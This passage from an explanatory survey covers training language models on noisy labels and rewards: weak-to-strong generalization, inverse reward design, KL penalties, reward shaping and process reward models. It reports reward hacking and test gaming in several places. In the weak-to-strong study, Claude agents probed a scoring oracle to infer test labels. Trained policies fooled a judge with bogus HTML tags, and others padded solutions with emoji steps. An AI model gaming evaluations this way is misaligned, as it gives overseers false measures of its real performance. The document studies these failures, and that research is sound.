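The last column follows from the label prices. At $257, the best mixture is about 1,200 weak labels and 135 trusted ones, which splits the money almost evenly. At $1,025, weak labels still make up 30% of the labels but cost only about $42, so the result is close to the five-task finding that trusted labels should get the whole budget.

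The price of weak labels matters a great deal in the middle of the range. When they cost $0.50 each, a budget of $257 bought an accuracy of only 63%. Better weak labels, from the larger Qwen-1.5 4B, improved the results of using weak labels alone and reduced the advantage of mixing. Putting two weakly labelled examples in front of each question cost almost nothing and raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%.

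The budgets exclude the 8,000 trusted labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train their weak labeler, nearly twice as many as the largest budget in the table could buy. A developer who had those labels could have trained the student on them directly. The experiment is therefore a better guide for developers who already have a cheap labeler, such as an AI judge that works from a prompt.

Stronger students needed the weak labels less. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Mallen and Belrose used weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 trusted labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten trusted labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which it needed weak labels. Its size may not be the only reason, since OpenAI had already trained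 it to answer questions and may have made other optimizations in its training service.

Later evidence on model size is mixed. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 trusted preference labels and used it to label more pairs. Models trained on the probe's labels did about as well as models trained on between 1,000 and 2,500 trusted labels. That range was the same for every model size tested, so the noisy labels were not clearly less valuable for larger models. The task may matter more than model size, because a large model already knows the answers to most exam questions but may not know what an expert values in a research plan. In Ye and Benton's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to learn this from expert feedback.

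### Students that are stronger than their labeler

A noisy first stage is more valuable if the student ends up better than the labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied when this happens. Their concern was future models whose work people can't reliably judge, and a small model took the place of the human supervisors. They trained it on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels alone. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had recovered:

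gap recovered = (student − labeler) / (same student trained on true labels − labeler)

If the labeler scores 60%, the student 70% and the student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles they recovered almost nothing from the weakest labelers, but sometimes more than 40% when the labeler was nearly as strong as the student. Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to ordinary alignment training. They usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

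Burns and colleagues suggest that students can beat their labelers because pretraining has already given them a good representation of the task, which the weak labels only have to elicit. In Bayesian terms, the student's pretraining is a prior and the weak labels are evidence. Larger students copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes, but they still copied some, and more as training went on. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with the true labels recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 more than choosing it with the weak labels. Those true labels came from the test set, so this measured the damage from overfitting and was not a usable method. Burns and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. With the weakest labeler and the strongest student, this raised the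 median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

One experiment used trusted labels after weak ones. A linear probe trained on true labels scored 72% on the original model's activations and 78% when the model had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%, so the noisy stage closed 60% of the gap between the first probe and full training. It made the right answer easier to read from the activations, even where the model's own answers had picked up the labeler's mistakes. A probe has few parameters to learn, so training one after the noisy stage may be a good way to use a small number of trusted labels.

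The poor results on human preferences looked like the main obstacle for alignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to that task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the labeler and a four-billion-parameter one as the student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which recovered 97% in five days.

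The 97% probably overstates what weak labels can do. The agents could not see the true labels directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and each score gave them some information about those trusted labels. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best, and some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The best method did work on mathematics and coding data after some tuning. Another method, which relied on what the student knew before training, failed on code.

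One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, combines a prior with a model of the labeler's errors. The prior is the student's prediction for each pair before training, and the labeler's estimated reliability on similar pairs determines how far a weak label moves it. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, and the labeler picks B. If the labeler is right 90% of the time on such pairs, the chance for A falls to 21%. If it is right 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 61%, and if it is right half the time, the chance stays at 70%. The student then trains on these probabilities, and its new predictions improve the estimates of the labeler's reliability.

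Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They found that the model's untrained preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect this was because the model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately. They did not try letting it reason first.

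*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to choose one of the two sources for each question. If the classifier predicts that the strong model knows the answer, training uses the model's own answer. Otherwise, training uses the weak label, averaged with the labels of similar questions. This improved results with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen labeler and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. However, training the classifier to recognize what the strong model knows requires questions with trusted answers.

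All these methods depend on the student not sharing the labeler's mistakes. *CritICL* (2026) compared small and large models of the same family and found that the types of failure common in the small models were also common in the large ones, with rank correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. The models don't necessarily fail on the same questions, but a student is unlikely to correct a mistake it would have made itself. Burns and colleagues raise a similar worry about human labels. Models learn from so much human writing that human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors.

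### Critiques as weak supervision

A weak model may be able to point out that a proof skips a case even if it can't tell whether the proof is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore asked weak models for critiques instead of labels. The strong model writes an answer, the weak model comments on it, and the strong model revises. With Phi-4-14B as the strong model and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini as the critic, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

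Some of this gain may come from the chance to revise rather than from anything in the critique. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, but they did test bad critiques. Where they could, they picked one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and used it for all 16 attempts at the same problem. These are the shares of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts:

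| | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Harmful critique reused | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Each answer's own critique | 90.8% | 90.4% |

On IFEval, even harmful critiques produced most of the gain, so the second attempt probably mattered more than what the critique said. But harmful critiques completely removed the gain on GPQA Diamond, so the critique's content clearly mattered.

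To train the strong model, Jin and colleagues kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revision. They then trained the model, without showing it the critique, to match the next-word probabilities it would have given after reading the critique. The critiques guide the training, but a trusted check removes those that lead to wrong revisions, so a misleading critique does little harm unless the revised answer happens to be right. The method requires a correctness check for every revision, which developers lack on tasks too hard to judge.

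After this training, the average IFEval score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 other GPQA questions, the average score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. Jin and colleagues did not report a model trained on the correctness check alone, so it is unclear how much the critiques added.

### A written reward as evidence about the true one

A noisy signal can be reliable in familiar situations and meaningless in new ones, so the single number used so far can't fully describe a judge's worth as a prior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) built this idea into a method for interpreting reward functions that people write by hand. In its example, a robot's designer expects only grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which the designer never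 considered, so the reward gives lava an arbitrary value.

The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

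P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose the designer chose to write "avoid grass" rather than "ignore grass". If grass is bad, "avoid grass" leads to a route worth 5 and "ignore grass" to one worth 3. If grass is harmless, these values are reversed, because avoiding it makes the route longer. With β = 1, a designer who knows that grass is bad writes "avoid grass" with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%, and one who knows it is harmless writes it with probability 12%. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the designer's choice raises the probability that grass is bad to 88%. With β = 0.1, the probability rises only to 55%.

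The training environment contains no lava, so a true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it assign the same value to every route there. The designer would be equally likely to write "avoid grass" under either reward, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava, however large β is.

These probabilities are hard to calculate exactly because the formula has to account for every reward the designer could have written and the behaviour each would produce. One of the paper's approximations computes how a robot would behave under the written reward in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert. Like *m* in the physician's example, β is the number of pretend observations that the noisy signal is worth, but these observations cover only situations the designer considered.

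The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty, which maximizing the average reward would ignore. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled possible true rewards and chose routes that did well under the worst of them. On grid maps where 5% of the test terrain was lava, the robot using this method entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also helped with a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed during training but one later registered lava as the target. The literal robot headed for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected. The method did less well when the written reward depended on a classifier's predictions about the terrain.

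A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids valuable surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to resolving such cases. Having designers write more reward functions can also help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment and inferred one true reward from all of them.

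The original method handles only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it must solve a planning problem during each inference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the first restriction by allowing any set of true rewards for which Bayesian inference is feasible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model the designer's errors as random, which is a harder problem. A designer who always confuses long answers with good ones would write a reward for length every time, and the method would treat each one as further evidence that length is what matters.

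## Noisy signals as regularizers and shaping terms

Training on noisy labels first and trusted ones second gives a developer only indirect control over how much of the judge's influence survives. A more direct method keeps the judge in the objective while the model trains on trusted labels:

loss = trusted loss + λ × disagreement with the judge

The second term is a regularizer. A larger λ makes the model match the judge more closely and fit the trusted labels less well.

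### When a penalty acts like a prior

Suppose again that the judge approves 80% of answers and the physician marks 15 out of 30 right. Let *p* be the estimated success rate. The trusted loss, summed over the 30 labels, is −15 log p − 15 log(1 − p), and the disagreement with the judge is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p). The total is smallest at

p = (15 + 0.8λ) / (30 + λ)

With λ = 20 the estimate is 62%, the same as with a prior equivalent to 20 trusted labels. So λ has the same effect as *m* did there, as long as the trusted loss is a sum.

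Most training code averages the loss over examples instead. Dividing everything by 30 turns the coefficient of 20 into 2/3, which makes no difference at first. But if the developer leaves it at 2/3 while the physician keeps grading, and half the answers keep turning out right, the judge's total weight grows as fast as the evidence against it:

| Trusted labels | Fixed total weight (20) | Fixed weight per example (2/3) |
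|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 300 | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | 62.0% |

With a fixed weight per example, the bias from the noisy signal never shrinks. For the signal to act like a prior, the developer has to reduce its coefficient in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of trusted labels *n* grows.

The best λ depends on how biased the judge is. These are the typical errors of the estimate, in percentage points, with 30 trusted labels and a true success rate near 50%:

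| λ | Judge is 11 points off | Judge is 30 points off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the judge) | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.7 | 29.1 |

A value of λ that gains two points with the better judge loses four with the worse one. The usual way to choose λ is to train with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out trusted labels, but this comparison is imprecise when there are few labels. If two values of λ produce graders that disagree on 10% of answers, the difference in their accuracy, measured on 100 held-out labels, has a standard error of about three points.

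The choice of loss also affects how much the student learns from uncertain labels. Let *w* be the teacher's probability that an answer is right and *f* the student's. Ordinary cross-entropy, −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f), is smallest when f = w. Reverse cross-entropy swaps w and f, giving −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w). It pushes f towards the teacher's preferred label with a gradient of size |log(w/(1 − w))|, which is 2.9 when the teacher is 95% sure but only 0.4 at 60%, so uncertain labels have little influence. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that GPT-2 students trained with reverse cross-entropy consistently beat those trained with the ordinary version. Reverse cross-entropy should reduce the effect of errors the teacher is unsure about, but a confident error still influences the student as much as an equally confident correct label.

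### Staying close to a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, "regularization" usually means something else. The noisy signal is the reward, and the penalty keeps the policy close to a *reference policy*, normally the model before reinforcement learning began. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy's probability / reference's probability). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-reward answers:

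best policy(answer) ∝ reference(answer) × exp(reward / β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

We can use the formula to see what the penalty does about an exploitable error. Suppose half the reference policy's answers are right and earn 0.8 on average, and the wrong ones earn nothing unless they contain a keyword, which guarantees a reward of 1. One wrong answer in a hundred contains it. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

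| β | Right | Wrong, no keyword | Wrong, with keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 68.6% | 30.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | under 0.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 64.7% | under 0.1% | 35.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 99.5% |

A well-chosen penalty works very well here because the keyword was initially rare. But keyword answers become more likely relative to correct ones at every β, and lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 makes a good policy useless. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that "does not repair the proxy itself", and argues for improving the reward instead.

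Random errors mostly slow training down when there is no penalty, but with the penalty they lower the accuracy at which training settles, as Gupta and Joshi note. The formula shows that this happens because random errors shrink the gap in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to *J*. If the reference policy is right 25% of the time and β = 0.5, the best policy is right 71% of the time with a perfect verifier and 57% with *J* = 0.7. Training for longer doesn't help, but lowering β to 0.35 would bring accuracy back to 71%.

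A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward contains rare, enormous errors. Suppose one answer in a million gets a mistaken reward of 10,000. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10, while its KL divergence is only about 0.006. The other 99.9% of its answers need not improve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true quality. It also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed but has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

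Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found for 1% of answers would have produced more than 13 units of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, since its rewards are bounded. But the reassuring half of the theory assumes that a judge's errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they seldom are.

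Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both the benefit and the cost. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, rewarding them either with fixed rules for correctness and format or with the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the right answer. These are the final accuracies:

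| | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the judge's flaws ruined the larger model, and policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. With the rule-based reward, the penalty only hurt performance, lowering the smaller model's score by eight points. In line with this result, several teams have recently dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards.

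The gradient penalty in the last row is Ackermann and colleagues' own method. It penalizes the size of the policy's gradient, which favours solutions where small changes to the policy barely change the reward. They argue that reward hacking tends to occur at sharp peaks in the reward, such as where an odd bit of formatting raises the score. They concede that the method could also favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. This might happen with a judge that slightly overrates every long answer.

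Even with a trusted reward, a KL penalty can protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced RLVR, tested different values of the penalty's weight, β, using exact checks on mathematics answers as the reward. Weaker penalties let the policy drift further, and its average score across all the developers' tests usually fell as it drifted. During RLVR, the final 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average safety score fell from 87.2% to 85.5%.

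### Rewarding a student for confidence

A third kind of regularizer pulls a student towards its own predictions, so that it can overrule its teacher. This is the confidence term behind the large gains that Burns and colleagues reported in their weak-to-strong experiments. If CE is cross-entropy, *f* the student's prediction, *w* the teacher's label and *f̂* the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, their loss is

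(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

which is the same as training on the blended label (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825, and the student keeps its opinion. With α = 0.2 the label is 0.44, and the student gives way.

Two details stop the student from simply reinforcing its first guesses. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounded up, which keeps the student from becoming confident that every answer is right but assumes the share of right answers is known.

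The term reduced overfitting to the teacher. When the gap between student and teacher was large, choosing the stopping point with true labels improved recovery by about 15 points without the term and about 5 with it. But small students did slightly worse with the term, as did students on some individual datasets.

Later tests on smaller, open models were mostly disappointing. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The confidence term improved results on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), so results on some of the other five must have dropped by a fairly large amount. Mallen and Belrose added the term to the weak stage of their two-stage training and got 69% with it and 70% without it at a budget of $65, and 76% and 77% at $257. Those differences are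 within the noise, but they show no sign of a benefit. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* reports a slight improvement with α at only 0.2, a value chosen because the term can be unstable in small batches.

Model size could explain the contrast, since the large gains came from students in the GPT-4 family. The confidence term adds no outside information, so it helps when the student's initial prediction is better than the teacher's label but reinforces the error when the student is confidently wrong. EleutherAI's researchers conclude that someone still has to check the result against a validation set more reliable than the training labels.

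### A bonus that leaves the best answer unchanged

All of these penalties can change which policy is best, but reinforcement learning has one way of adding a noisy signal that provably does not. *Reward shaping* gives a learner extra rewards along the way to guide it, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when these rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

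Let s₀ be the prompt, s₁ the answer after one step, s₂ after two, and so on up to the finished answer s_T. A *potential* Φ assigns a number to each of these states. It could be a process reward model's score for the partial answer, or anything else. Each step earns a bonus equal to the change in potential, Φ(new state) − Φ(old state). Adding up the bonuses, every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

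total bonus = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every finished answer has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every answer to that prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the best answer stays the best, however bad the potential is. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, the bonus becomes γΦ(new) − Φ(old) and the result still holds.

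Adding the raw step scores to the outcome reward lacks this property. Suppose answer A is right and answer B is wrong, but the PRM prefers B's steps. It scores A's three steps 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and each of B's 0.9. Let the prompt have a potential of 0.5:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw scores | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B, raw scores | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |
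| A, changes in potential | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, changes in potential | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |

With raw scores as the bonus, the wrong answer gets a higher total reward than the right one, and repeating a step that scores 0.9 would add another 0.9 each time. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, the −0.9 at the end of B cancels the bonuses from its earlier steps. The right answer's total is then exactly 1 higher, as it would be with no bonus, and repeating a step adds nothing.

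*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains the converse result that, without further assumptions about the task, any bonus that lacks this form may change the best policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) later connected shaping to priors. For learners that estimate the future reward from each action, adding a potential-based bonus leads to the same updates as adding the potential to their initial estimates.

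### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem establishes which policy is best but not which one training will reach. If GRPO scores each answer by its total reward, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, and the bonus has no effect. The bonus can affect training only if steps receive separate credit.

If each step gets credit for all the rewards from that point on, its total is the outcome minus the potential just before the step. For the second step, this is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 in A and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 in B. The potential works as a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy should do from there. A good baseline makes updates less noisy and a bad one makes them noisier, but in a plain policy gradient neither changes their average direction.

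If each step instead gets credit mainly for its own bonus, the policy receives both guidance and the PRM's mistakes sooner. B's first step earns +0.4 and A's earns nothing. The correction comes only at the end of the answer, and training on a fixed budget may stop before the policy has recovered.

Small changes to the bonus can also void the guarantee. If a developer clips every bonus to between −0.3 and 0.3, A's bonuses add up to −0.4 and B's to 0, and A's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.6. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses potential-based rewards as an experimental control, states two easily missed conditions: the potential must be zero at the end, and the bonus must use the same discount as the rewards.

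*SHAPE* (2026) applies shaping to language-model reasoning with a discount that varies with length. Suppose only the bonus is discounted, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0.9. A step that makes no progress then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, which discourages padding but makes the total depend on length. *SHAPE* reports better results with far fewer tokens, so giving up the strict guarantee may be worthwhile, but those gains can't be attributed to the theorem.

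Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the reward it is added to. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping function to a reward model's score. If such a function is potential-based, the best policy is still the one that the reward model scores highest, even if people would prefer a different one.

### Adding noisy scores to a verifiable reward

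Many developers have tried the simpler approach of adding a model's scores to an exact check, with poor results. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on competition mathematics. Adding an outcome reward model's estimate of correctness to the exact check gave no improvement, probably because the check already supplied that information. Adding a process reward model's raw step scores made the model worse. It learned to pad its solutions with steps of a single word or an emoji, and one padded solution earned a total reward of about 146.

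One of their remedies, Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so the padding no longer increased the reward. Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but when the differences are summed and cancel, a PRM score from the answer itself remains. Delta therefore limits the PRM's contribution without removing it.

Other attempts had similar results. *Tulu 3* found that exact checks alone beat exact checks plus reward-model scores on grade-school mathematics, and that adding the scores made results noisier. Across three model sizes and two datasets, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports no benefit from step rewards based on AI judges, rules or the model's own uncertainty, some of which were blended with the outcome reward. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) multiplied a visual reward model's score by a trained verifier's probability of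 success. On a drawer-opening task, this gave 56 and 52 successes out of 64 in two runs, compared with 55 and 53 for the verifier alone.

*Tulu 3* also reports a more encouraging result for the same kind of noisy source, used to initialize the training algorithm's value network, which estimates how much reward to expect from a partial answer. Starting this network from a general reward model gave the best mathematics scores and higher average scores than starting it from the policy's own weights. The reward model added noise when it was part of the reward, but it was useful as a first guess that exact checks could later correct.

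## How process reward models get cheap step labels, and where those labels fail

Many of a process reward model's (PRM's) mistakes come from its training labels. Developers can check the last step of a forty-step solution against an answer key, but not the other thirty-nine. To label those, they can pay people to read them, have a model try to finish the solution from each one, or use an AI judge.

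### People who read the steps

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake in a solution. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the first mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After removing ambiguous problems and annotators who often disagreed with others, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems.

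These labels improved the reasoning more than the answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of the solutions whose answers were right, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with human-written solutions and a PRM. These are rough estimates, because the raters often disagreed. Using a reward model trained only on outcome labels lowered the rate to 5.5%. Its predictions at each step agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, which surprised the researchers.

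In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels for harder, competition-style problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, annotators had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. This fairly low threshold may help explain why about a fifth of the labels are reportedly wrong.

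Lightman and colleagues' process reward model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time when choosing among 1,860 answers to each problem. It beat majority voting and an outcome reward model trained on about ten times as much data. They did not use the process reward model to train the model that wrote the answers.

### Finishing the solution from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a second model, the completer. It starts from a given step and writes *N* different endings to the solution, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The step then gets one of two labels:

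soft label = share of the *N* endings that reach the right answer
hard label = 1 if at least one ending does, otherwise 0

Suppose a pharmacist has 12 boxes of 15 tablets, throws away 30 damaged tablets and divides the rest equally among five wards. Each ward should get 30. A model's solution contains a slip in the subtraction, and the completer writes eight endings from each step:

| Step | Endings that reach 30 | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
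|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | right |
| 180 − 30 = 160 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | wrong |
| 160 / 5 = 32 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

Two of the endings after the second step redo the subtraction and get 150. The hard label therefore marks the second step as correct despite its error, and places the first mistake one step too late.

Eight endings also give a blurred estimate. If the completer recovers from this slip a quarter of the time, the soft label has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/8), or about 0.15, so it could easily come out at 0.125 or 0.375. The hard label can go wrong in both directions. A wrong step passes if the completer recovers even once, and a right step fails if the problem is so hard that the completer never finishes it. More endings reduce one error and increase the other:

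| Endings per step | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step passes (completer recovers 25% of the time) | 68% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Right step fails (completer succeeds 5% of the time) | 81% | 66% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues saw the first of these effects when they checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four endings per step and became less accurate with more, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of endings grew, although PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well. The labels were much worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions, which is discouraging for problems that no model has been trained on.

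The method still produced a useful reward. Reinforcement learning with the PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. With an outcome reward model, the accuracies were 81.8% and 31.3%.

Sampling is cheaper than human annotation but still takes a lot of compute, since labeling a forty-step solution with eight endings per step means generating 320 endings. *SCAN* (2025) identifies this compute and the noise in the labels as the method's two main problems.

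### Sampled, judged and human labels compared

An AI judge can grade every step of a solution in one reading, without an answer key. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared all three sources of step labels. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the same 860,000 solutions that they had labelled by sampling. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels and tested how well it could pick the best of eight answers and, on ProcessBench, find the first wrong step or recognize that there was none. ProcessBench's F1 score combines a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones.

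| Step labels | Training samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding mistakes, and it used the least data. But it came third at picking answers, and none of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

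Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to right answers reached through flawed steps, which become more common as problems get harder. A PRM tested on picking the best of eight solutions gets credit for accepting these answers. Labels made by sampling also train it to accept them, because such a label predicts whether the final answer will be right but is a poor indicator of whether the current step is correct. In solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

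Sampled labels also seem to make PRMs reject correct solutions to hard problems. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on the new sampled labels recognized only 41% of the flawless solutions as correct, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if the completer often failed to reach the right answer from a correct step. Requiring more than one successful completion to label a step correct made results worse.

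To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if sampling and the judge put the first mistake at the same step. This filter would drop the pharmacist's solution, because sampling puts the mistake at step three and a good judge would put it at step two. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed, but not the amount of labelling, since every solution needs both kinds of label before they can be compared.

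The team also used the filter on the training data for its released models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger judge used in the filtering scored 61.2. The filter still keeps a wrong label when the judge and the completer agree on it, which happens when the judge misses a mistake that the completer easily recovers from.

Some developers avoid both kinds of noise by generating the reasoning with a program. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates correct and faulty chains of symbolic reasoning, in which each step applies a stated rule to stated facts. The program can determine whether each step is valid, so the labels are exact, but the method only works for reasoning that such rules can express.

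### Step rewards from outcome labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) dispenses with step labels altogether. It trains a reward model on outcome labels, but builds the score from the probabilities that two language models assign to the answer:

score = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under a reference model)

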